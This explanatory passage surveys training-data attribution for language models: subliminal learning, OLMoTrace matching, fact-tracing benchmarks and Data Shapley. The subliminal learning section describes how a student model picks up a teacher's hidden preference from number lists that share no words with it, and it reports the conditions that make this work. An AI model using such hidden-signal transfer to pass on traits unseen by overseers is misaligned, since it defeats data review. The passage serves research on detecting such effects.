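4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 responses to each.

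Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses before training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and in 50.4% afterward.

No method that compares texts could trace this change to its cause. A search for the student's words would return pages about wolves from its earlier training. The number lists share no words with the response, and no reader would say that a list such as "412, 533, 654" supports the claim that the wolf is the best animal. Yet without the 10,000 lists, the student would be the original model, with a rate of 8.9%, so together the lists raised the rate by 41.5 percentage points. Removing a single list would probably change very little.

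*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) suggests that part of the signal lies in statistical patterns across the whole dataset, such as how often each number occurs. Students trained on synthetic lists that kept only some of the patterns in the teacher's numbers still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, across four traits and three versions of a small model. Someone reading the lists one at a time would probably miss such patterns.

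The effect also seems to require the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with an OLMo teacher and a Qwen student, and then with the roles reversed. In four of the six tests, the student mentioned the animal less often than before, and the largest increase, for dogs, was from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. Its teacher had learned to count letters and then wrote answers to general instructions. A student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters after training on those answers. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

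The same list of numbers can therefore change one model's behaviour but not another's, whereas a source that corroborates a statement does so regardless of the model.

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues got the 50.4% figure with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the model's original parameters and learning a small correction to them. A setting called the rank controls how complex the correction can be. The wolf effect peaked at rank 32 and was nearly gone by rank 512, at 10.3%. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When they trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's usual system prompt and tested it with none, the rate was only 12.9%.

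Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that it is usually absent when all parameters can change, but they restored it without LoRA by adding explicit penalties that constrain training. This suggests a broader cause than LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, but it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

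Subliminal learning is fragile, which limits how much it matters in practice, but it is just as useful as a counterexample. Because of this fragility, a forecast of the number lists' effect has to specify the base model and the training method as well as the data.

Someone could also miss the effect by testing for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can gain a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Similarly, Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, which a search for the string "wolf" does not count.

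### Where matching is useful

Matching can help readers check a claim, but they have to judge the reliability of the sources themselves. For most pre-training documents, OLMoTrace gives the URL of the original web page, so readers can see the passage in context. Finding the same sentence on ten pages doesn't mean that ten sources independently confirm it, since web pages often copy from one another.

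Exact matching is best suited to finding verbatim copying, because the match itself is what we are looking for. When OLMo 2 wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the line was not new, but not that it came from the fan fiction.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method to study how much OLMo 2 copied when it reasoned about moral problems in several languages. Little of the text matched in any language. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are usually much shorter than the reasoning behind them, so the difference does not show that training data had less effect on the decisions.

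Small edits can hide copying from an exact-match search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that appeared in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

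A match can also suggest why a model behaves as it does. OLMo 2 13B's responses gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pre-training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same wording in the post-training examples, so one hypothesis is that the model learned the date from them. This explanation is more convincing than most because web pages from 2022 are unlikely to contain a chatbot's statement that it was last updated in August 2023. After finding the match, Ai2 removed text with such dates from the 32B model's post-training data. To test the hypothesis directly, Ai2 would have to repeat the 13B model's post-training without those examples and ask it the same question.

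## Fact tracing: documents that state a fact and documents that change the model

Researchers can get some of the information that retraining would provide by deciding in advance what to teach a model. They choose facts that the model does not know, train it on documents that state them, mixed with many that do not, and record which documents state each fact. When the model later gives one of these facts, they can see how highly an attribution method ranks the documents that state it.

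Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named this task fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* and defined it as identifying the training examples that taught a language model to make a particular factual assertion. That definition is about causes, but the benchmark's list only records which documents state the fact. Worledge and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as using contributive methods to search for corroborative sources. The difference matters because experiments from 2022 to 2026 show that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that change the model most.

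### Scoring by words and scoring by gradients

BM25, which also ranks the documents in OLMoTrace, uses only the texts, not the model. For each word in the query, it adds this amount to a document's score:

weight × c(k + 1) / (c + k(1 − b + bℓ))

The weight is larger for words that occur in fewer documents. Here c is the number of times the word occurs in this document, and ℓ is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often 1.5 and 0.75. With these values, in a document of average length, one occurrence of a word adds the word's weight to the score, two add 1.43 times that weight, and ten add only 2.17 times.

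In a large collection, "Brandt" and "Lund" would be much rarer than "where" and "was", so BM25, given the question about Ida Brandt and its answer, would rank B ("Lund is the birthplace of Ida Brandt") above C ("Where was Ida Holm born?"). Simple word overlap ranked C above B.

A gradient comparison does use the model. Suppose that the training program takes one small step on a document z. The parameters move against the gradient of the loss on z, and the loss on a query q changes by approximately

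−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

where η is the size of the step and the dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, a step on z lowers the loss on the query. TracIn, the gradient method that Akyürek and colleagues tested, adds up these products over several versions of the model saved during training. Influence functions also correct for the curvature of the loss.

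Raw dot products favour documents with large gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and a query's gradient is (2, 1). A document with gradient (1, 1) scores 3, while one with gradient (10, −5) scores 15, although its direction is less like the query's. The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. The scores then become 0.95 and 0.60, and the order reverses.

### FTRACE: real facts and invented ones

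Akyürek and colleagues built two versions of their benchmark, FTRACE. FTRACE-TREX uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts that are annotated with the facts they express. The researchers made about 1.56 million training examples by hiding the subject or object of a fact, and trained the model to fill the gap. The 31,479 queries are requests for facts, written as template sentences. A query's true sources are all the training examples that express the requested fact, 83 on average.

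The original training of the model, Google's mT5-base, had already included all of Wikipedia. Akyürek and colleagues therefore tested the methods on facts that the model seemed to have learned from the new examples during further training (fine-tuning). For these facts, the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its first prediction afterward.

Calculating gradients for every example would have taken too much compute, so the researchers drew up a shortlist for each query. It contained all the true sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random examples. This makes the task easier for the gradient method because the shortlist leaves out most of the wrong documents that could outrank a true source.

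The main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if its highest-ranked true source is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second and 1/10 if it is in tenth, and these scores are averaged over all queries. BM25 scored 0.78 without any tuning. After extensive tuning, TracIn scored 0.49 with versions of the model saved during fine-tuning and 0.62 with versions saved during pre-training. Comparing the model's internal states scored 0.64, about the same as the better TracIn result. The shortlist could only help these methods, so BM25 would also have scored higher than them on the full dataset.

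Akyürek and colleagues suggested two reasons. Wikipedia sentences and template queries share many words, which favours BM25. The model may also have partly known the facts before fine-tuning, even when it answered incorrectly. They use the term saturation for what happens once a model predicts an answer well: the loss is near its minimum and the gradient is near zero, so a gradient method has little to compare.

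FTRACE-SYNTH removes both problems. Its facts link 5,000 invented entities, each with four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a document and a query can refer to the same entity in different words. The model answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterward. TracIn had a mean reciprocal rank of 1.00 and BM25 had 0.88. True sources made up 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results and 52% of BM25's. This version changes both the novelty of the facts and the wording that documents share with queries, so it does not show which mattered more. TracIn also still searched only a shortlist, and its lead might not have held in a search of the full dataset.

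### TrackStar: two tests of the same ranking

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did without the shortlist. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their gradient method, TrackStar, scored every passage for every query. It processes each gradient in five steps:

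1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage or query for nearly all of the model's parameters.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
3. Compress the billions of entries into 65,536 by mixing them in random proportions, which roughly preserves dot products.
4. Shrink the directions that many queries have in common. Otherwise, passages that merely resemble the wording of the question template score highly for all of them.
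5. Scale the result to a length of 1.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but they can serve any number of later queries.

The queries were 5,415 prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", each with its correct answer. Chang and colleagues tested the rankings in two ways. To measure support, they checked whether the retrieved passages entail the fact. For C4, they used another language model to judge entailment. They checked 200 of its judgments by hand and found a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 11%.

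Retraining the model without the passages was impractical, so the researchers estimated influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this for each of the top ten passages and averaged the changes.

They ran both tests on C4 and on a separate set of 19.6 million annotated Wikipedia sentences:

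| Collection and method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41 |
| Wikipedia, TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90 |
| Wikipedia, annotated sentences | | | +0.52 |
| C4, BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| C4, TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. Apart from labelling errors, the annotated sentences all state the fact, yet training on them also had a smaller effect than training on TrackStar's passages. Gecko, a separate model that compares the meanings of texts, gave results similar to BM25's.

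Testing a method on a shortlist can greatly overstate how well it would work on a full training set. TRAK, a gradient method introduced in *TRAK* (2023), had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong candidates per query, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of this failure to how TRAK computes its gradients and to the fact that it doesn't scale them to a common length.

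### Why influential passages may not state the fact

Chang and colleagues then looked at what TrackStar had retrieved from C4. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten results stated the fact. About another 40% at least partly matched the name of one of the entities.

Many of these partial matches could help a model guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top result was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the model lacks information about a person, it may rely on associations between names and nationalities. For a question about Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language, the top result stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess but does not entail that he spoke it.

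Other passages may make an answer more likely for a whole class of questions. When asked about the language of "Présent", the model wrongly answered "English". One of the top results was mostly a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and sometimes a few other languages. Such a passage could make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages.

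Some results were noise. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues note that long or repetitive passages can build up a high score from many weak similarities. Saturation is another possible cause, since passages that taught a common fact early in training may have almost no gradient by the end.

The gap between support and influence narrowed as models improved. TrackStar retrieved more passages that state the fact when the model was larger (from 154 million to 8 billion parameters) and when it had trained on more text. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on documents that state a fact, though a large gap remained even for their largest model.

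The test of influence suits TrackStar well because it measures the effect of one small training step, which is what a gradient comparison estimates. The test also adds a passage to a finished model, which is different from removing the passage before training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again may have no further effect.

### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

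BM25 beat the gradient methods in both of these studies, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that it trailed them in DATE-LM, a later benchmark. These benchmarks differ in their training text, queries and tasks, so it is hard to know why their results conflict. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues released the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which lets researchers change one property of the training data at a time.

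They fine-tune Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-4B on fictitious facts. In one task, the model learns functions that each return a fixed value, whatever the input. The function names and values are tokens the model has never seen. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in formats such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. A query such as "The output of f7(67) is" uses a phrase and an input that appear in none of the documents about f7. The other task teaches invented rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue, and any other suitcase goes to the Cedar queue.

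The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. They also ran a version of the function task with an equal number of distractors. A distractor copies the form of the query and gives the right value for the wrong function, as in "The output of g7(42) is v7".

The measure is recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method places in its top N. These results are for 50 functions, where a random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them. EK-FAC approximates influence functions for large models.

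| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 | EK-FAC with distractors | BM25 with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero for every N. No gradient method averaged more than 0.19 on the sorting rules, while BM25 scored 1.00. BM25 does so well because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own vocabulary, and these words appear in both the documents and the query.

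TRAK declines partly because it compresses the gradients so heavily. The published version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per gradient, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 as N rose from 1 to 50.

The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of having more documents per fact from the effect of repeating each one less often. Training lasts about 1,000 steps whatever the value of N, so the model processes each document 200 times when N is 1 and only four times when N is 50.

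### Dilution and the change of loss

Yu and colleagues traced the poor results to what they call dilution. A document about a function has about 250 tokens, but only a few give its value. A standard gradient score averages over all the tokens, so noise from the rest can hide the few that matter.

The usual loss makes this worse. For a token with probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. TRAK's gradients instead come from the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and Yu and colleagues applied the negative of this quantity to every token as a loss. The derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, and that of the negative log-odds is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first is the second multiplied by (1 − p), so

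cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

If the model has learned the fact and gives its answer token a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient for that token is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. For an incidental word with a probability of 0.2, it is 80%. The tokens that the model has learned best therefore contribute least to the score. This is the saturation problem that Akyürek and colleagues described, but here it occurs among the tokens of a single document.

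In one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the names of objects the highest scores, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the correct queue scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

The second change was to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. Yu and colleagues tested both changes on a plain gradient dot product, using a model trained on 50 documents per function plus distractors. Recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with the log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six gradient methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. TrackStar gained the least, but Yu and colleagues tested it without two of its corrections, the one for the typical size of each entry and the one for the query template.

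Some of this improvement doesn't depend on finding the right tokens. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging across a whole document favours it over one 20 times as long. Without selecting any tokens, using the log-odds and summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's average recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85.

On the sorting rules, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55, the best result for any gradient method but still far below BM25.

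Changing the loss also changes what the score estimates. One more training step on a document whose answer token already has a probability of 0.99 would change the model very little, and the cross-entropy gradient is correspondingly small. Removing the factor (1 − p) probably makes the score a better guide to what the document taught the model earlier, but a worse guide to the effect of another step. A method could therefore score higher on this benchmark but lower on the one-step test that Chang and colleagues used.

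### Is a list of fact-stating documents a fair test?

The argument for this test is strongest when the facts are fictitious. No document outside the training set mentions f7, so the model has no other way to learn its value. If Yu and colleagues removed every document about f7 and retrained the model, it could only guess. Together, these documents are a cause of the correct answer, and a method that ranks them below documents about other functions has missed that cause. The test is also repeatable, whereas scores based on retraining vary with the random order of the examples. Yu and colleagues argue that a method that agrees with these scores won't necessarily find the right documents.

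The main objection is that this argument applies to the documents as a group, while the methods score them one at a time. If 50 documents state the value of f7, each almost certainly has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, like documents A and B in the Ida Brandt example. A method that estimated these effects perfectly would score all 50 near zero, and a method with small errors could rank unrelated documents above them. Recall may therefore fall as N rises partly because each document has less influence.

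That objection does not apply when N is 1, because removing the only document about a function would remove the fact. In this setting, the plain dot product had a recall of 0.01 and TrackStar 0.22. Both are failures, and the change of loss largely fixes them.

Another objection is that documents outside the list can have real effects, as document D did in the Ida Brandt example. Training on the distractors may well affect the answer too, because they have the exact form of the query and end in the requested value. The models trained with distractors were less accurate (78% to 99%, compared with 100% without them when N was 5 or more), though they also trained for twice as many steps. We can't tell whether a method is wrong to give a particular distractor a high score without measuring the effect of removing that distractor.

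BM25's success casts doubt on the benchmark, because BM25 would produce the same ranking for a model that had never trained on any of these documents. Even a perfect score therefore cannot show that a method detects influence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut.

### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues also used FTRACE-TREX to test influence more directly. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and chose 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. The benchmark lists 11,522 training examples that state these facts. Each method then selected the same number of examples to remove, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model again without them. For comparison, models retrained on all the data answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions correctly.

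| Examples removed | Share of the listed examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts of the same types (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK, published version | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, published version | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |

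Removing every example that states the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC chose, which included just over a quarter of those that state the facts, lowered it by 46 points. Yu and colleagues report that *TRAK* had found the same pattern on this benchmark. BM25 was far better at retrieving the listed examples, but removing the examples TRAK chose lowered accuracy more.

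These results show that the argument for the list, which applies to fictitious facts, does not apply to FTRACE-TREX, where the model had other sources, including the Wikipedia text in its pre-training data. A wrong first answer before fine-tuning does not prove that the model had learned nothing about the fact. The list also leaves out indirect evidence. For example, Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu.

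Changing the loss helped here too, increasing the drop by 32 points for TRAK and 15 for EK-FAC. This is better evidence than the gains in recall that the change improves estimates of influence, because the test does not depend on which examples state the fact. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference. The experiment covers only 50 facts and one small model, and the figures for BM25 and the full list come from three retraining runs, compared with eight for the other methods.

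A large drop also doesn't show that a method found the source of one particular fact, because removing EK-FAC's choices lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same types, such as other people's birthplaces. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the removed examples teach the general pattern of an answer, much as document D did. Subtracting this wider damage still leaves a drop of about 32 points for EK-FAC and 8 for the full list. But someone who used EK-FAC's ranking to make a model forget 50 facts would make it forget many others too.

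## Data Shapley: dividing a model's performance among its training examples

Fact tracing ranks documents for one fact at a time. A hospital that lends patient records to a shared diagnostic model may instead want to know how much credit it should get for the model's overall accuracy. The usual method for dividing this credit is the Shapley value, which we used in the Ida Brandt example to divide a value of 1 among four documents.

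Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in his 1953 paper *A value for n-person games*, which asked how much the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. In the games he studied, players can cooperate, and every group of players has a known joint reward. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treated training as such a game. The players are the training examples, and the reward of a group S is v(S), the performance of a model trained on those examples alone. Ghorbani and Zou called an example's share of the total reward its Data Shapley value.

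### The formula and the four axioms

For a training set D of n examples, example i receives

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S of the other examples, |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula therefore averages the example's marginal contributions within each size of set and then averages the n results. In the Ida Brandt example without the useless document C, document D's average marginal contributions to sets of zero, one and two documents are 0, 1 and 1, so its share is 2/3.

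Shapley derived the formula from axioms, which researchers in machine learning usually list as four. The first three are the fairness rules from Cherian's slides:

- Null player: a useless example, such as document C, receives nothing. A duplicate is not useless in this sense, because it would help if the other copy were missing.
- Symmetry: examples with the same effect receive equal shares. Lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, explain that only a player's role in the game matters. What an example cost to collect does not count.
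- Additivity: shares of separate scores add up, so a developer can compute shares for each test question and sum them.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total. If an untrained classifier scores 50% by guessing and the trained one scores 80%, there are 30 points to divide.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three axioms and state that these determine the formula up to a constant multiple. This is not quite right, because the Banzhaf values in the Ida Brandt example also satisfy these axioms but are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values. The Banzhaf values give D three times as much as A, while the Shapley values give D four times as much.

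With efficiency included, only one division is possible. Take the rule for Ida Brandt in the form used earlier, v = AD + BD − ABD, and treat each term as a small game. In the game AD, the value is 1 if both A and D are present. B and C never affect the value, so they get 0. A and D have the same role, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/2. By the same reasoning, B and D get 1/2 each in the game BD, and A, B and D get 1/3 each in ABD. By additivity, D gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 in the full game, and A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Every performance measure breaks down into terms like these, so the axioms determine each example's share for any measure.

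Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms single out the Shapley value even if they hold only for the game in question, the same game played by fewer players, and sums and differences of these. This addresses a possible objection that the argument for the Shapley value applies the axioms to imaginary games, when the developer has only one model's performance to divide.

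### What the axioms leave open

The axioms specify how to divide a given v, but not which learning algorithm and test should define it. These choices can change the shares a great deal.

Ghorbani and Zou measured how the learning algorithm affects data values, using medical data from 22 centres in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They valued each centre's data for predicting ten cancers with logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The rank correlation between the centres' values under logistic regression and the random forest averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. Between logistic regression and nearest neighbours, it averaged 0.32. For one cancer it was −0.17, so centres with higher values under one algorithm tended to have lower values under the other.

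The test set matters as much. Ghorbani and Zou valued face photographs used to train a gender classifier. Only 21% of the photographs showed women, but the test set was balanced by sex and skin colour. All the photographs with negative values were of men, and the most valuable 20% were of women. In hospital readmission data, groups of patients from racial minorities tended to receive lower values. If a group makes up 5% of a test set, better predictions for that group can raise overall accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. A developer who collected less of a group's data because its values were low could make the model worse for that group. Readers raised this risk in the comments on a blog summary of the work, *Data Shapley* (2019).

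*CS-Shapley* (2022) argues that overall accuracy is also an imprecise way to distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Suppose one example corrects five predictions in its own class, while another corrects ten in its own class but causes five errors in a different class. Both raise the total number of correct predictions by five, so they have the same effect on overall accuracy.

### Estimating the shares

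Exact computation needs the value of every subset. Four documents have 16 subsets, but 1,000 examples have about 10³⁰¹, and each value requires training a model, as *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) points out. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the shares by sampling, with an algorithm called truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
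2. Add them one at a time. After each addition, train a model on the examples so far and credit the new example with the change in performance.
3. Stop once performance is within a small tolerance of the full model's. Credit the remaining examples in this order with zero.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each example's credits until the averages settle.

The tolerance reflects how much the score would vary with a different sample of test cases. In the order D, A, B, C, the Ida Brandt model reaches its full value of 1 after two documents, so the algorithm would give B and C zero credit without training again, which is exactly right in this case. On real data, stopping early ignores any small gains or losses the later examples would have caused.

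Ghorbani and Zou compared the estimates with exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995. On larger datasets, where they could not compute exact values, stopping after the first 25% of each order gave a ranking that correlated at about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

Gradient Shapley, a version that needs less computation, trains one model for each random order of the examples. It makes a single pass, updating the model on one example at a time, and credits each example with the change in performance after its update. Its values correlated at 0.86 with those from truncated Monte Carlo on breast cancer data, but only at 0.57 and 0.62 on two image datasets with some wrong labels.

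### Removing the highest and lowest shares

To test whether the values identify useful data, Ghorbani and Zou removed examples in order of value and retrained. They trained logistic regression models to predict breast cancer and skin cancer, using for each the records of 1,000 UK Biobank patients, half of whom were later diagnosed with that cancer. With all the data, accuracy was 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. Accuracy fell when they removed the patients with the highest values first and rose when they removed those with the lowest values first. Removing patients in order of leave-one-out effect worked only slightly better than removing them at random.

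The Data Shapley paper also tested whether Shapley values help find wrong labels. In a set of 3,000 emails, 600 had the wrong spam label, and in each of two sets of 1,000 images, 100 had the wrong label. Checking examples from the lowest Shapley value upwards would find the errors sooner than using leave-one-out effects, which did no better than a random search for two of the three models.

The largest improvements came from using the values to adapt a model to new data. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions with an image search and valued each by its contribution to a model's performance on 400 expert-labelled images. They then dropped the pictures with negative values, gave the more valuable ones more weight, and retrained. Accuracy on another 400 expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. The same procedure raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% for the gender classifier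 and from 87.5% to 90.1% for tagging veterinary notes. These results do not show how much of the improvement came from removal and how much from reweighting. The procedure also used expert-labelled images that the original model did not have, and the experiment did not compare it with training on those images directly.

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, repeated the removal test with 2,000 chest X-rays, of which 10% had the label "pneumonia". About 41.5% of the images had negative values. Removing the most valuable images hurt the model, and removing the least valuable improved its accuracy, while random removal had little effect. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 images:

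| Images | Wrong labels in the original dataset |
|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest values | 65 |
| 100 with the highest values | 22 |
| 100 chosen at random | 20 |

Although a low value was a good sign of a wrong label, a high value did not indicate that the label was correct. The 100 most valuable images were all labeled "pneumonia", and 22 of them were mislabeled. Images with that label were rare in the training set but made up about half of the set used to measure performance, so each had a large effect on the result. The 22 mislabeled images all showed some other abnormality, which probably still helped the model separate sick lungs from healthy ones.

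### Changing the weights: Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia) keep the marginal contributions but weight them differently.

The inclusion probability p from the Ida Brandt example makes the difference easy to see. A's average contribution was p(1 − p) and D's was 1 − (1 − p)², and setting p to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf values. Averaging equally over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values. Beta Shapley also averages over p, but with weights from a beta distribution, a family of curves that can favour small sets or large ones. The last row of this table uses a weight that falls in a straight line to zero at p = 1, and so favours small sets:

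| Weights | A | B | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley: all p equally | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Data Banzhaf: p = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Beta Shapley: smaller p favoured | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Both methods keep the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms but drop efficiency. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not critical in machine learning, which is true when the values are used to rank examples but not when they are used to set payments.

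In return, both methods cope better with the randomness of training. Adding one example to a large set may change performance less than chance variation between training runs does. Favouring small sets gives more weight to the cases where an example's effect is large enough to see. Kwon and Zou report that Beta Shapley did better than the leading methods at finding wrong labels, choosing subsamples to learn from, and identifying the points whose addition or removal matters most.

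Data Banzhaf reduces the noise instead. Suppose someone trains one model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten examples, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. An example's value is a weighted average of 512 differences between scores. The Banzhaf value weights them equally, which minimizes the error of the average, at about 0.06σ. The Shapley value gives a tenth of its weight to the difference between a model trained on the example alone and an untrained model, and another tenth to the leave-one-out difference. Averaging does little to reduce the errors in these two heavily weighted differences, so the total error is about 0.22σ.

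A smaller error does not guarantee a better ranking, because the weights also change how far apart the true values are. With 1,000 examples, over 99% of the Banzhaf weight falls on sets of roughly 450 to 550 examples, compared with about 10% of the Shapley weight. The Banzhaf value therefore barely reflects what an example would be worth to someone with little data.

### In-Run Data Shapley: shares of one training run

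All of these values describe a training procedure, averaged over many possible datasets. A deployed model comes from one run on one dataset, and that run's random starting point and order of examples may have made some examples matter more than they would on average. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this case called In-Run Data Shapley, which needs no retraining.

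At each update, the training program subtracts the sum of the gradients from a batch of examples, scaled by a step size η, from the parameters. In-Run Data Shapley treats every update as a separate game among the examples in the batch. The value of a subset is how far the loss on a chosen query would fall in that update if the program used only that subset's gradients. An example's final share is the sum of its shares over all the updates. By efficiency, the shares of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

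Computing even one of these games exactly would mean trying every subset of a batch, so Wang, Mittal and colleagues use approximations. For a small update, the fall in loss is close to a sum of separate effects, and the share of example z is

η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

where q is the query. This is the dot product behind TracIn, the gradient method in the fact-tracing experiments. In fact, Wang, Mittal and colleagues show that the total over a run equals the idealised form of TracIn. But under this approximation, an example makes the same contribution to every subset, so Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out weights would all give it the same share. The axioms therefore do not favour the Shapley value over the others here.

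The weights start to matter when examples overlap, and accounting for overlap requires a second-order approximation. This approximation subtracts a term from each example's first-order share that depends on the curvature of the query's loss and on the other gradients in the batch. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the loss on the query is (θ − 1)²/2. θ is now 0, so the loss is 0.5. Two identical documents in the same batch would each move θ by 0.2. The first-order share of each is 0.2, for a total of 0.4. But moving θ to 0.4 lowers the loss only to 0.18, a fall of 0.32. The second-order share of each document is 0.16, which gives the correct total.

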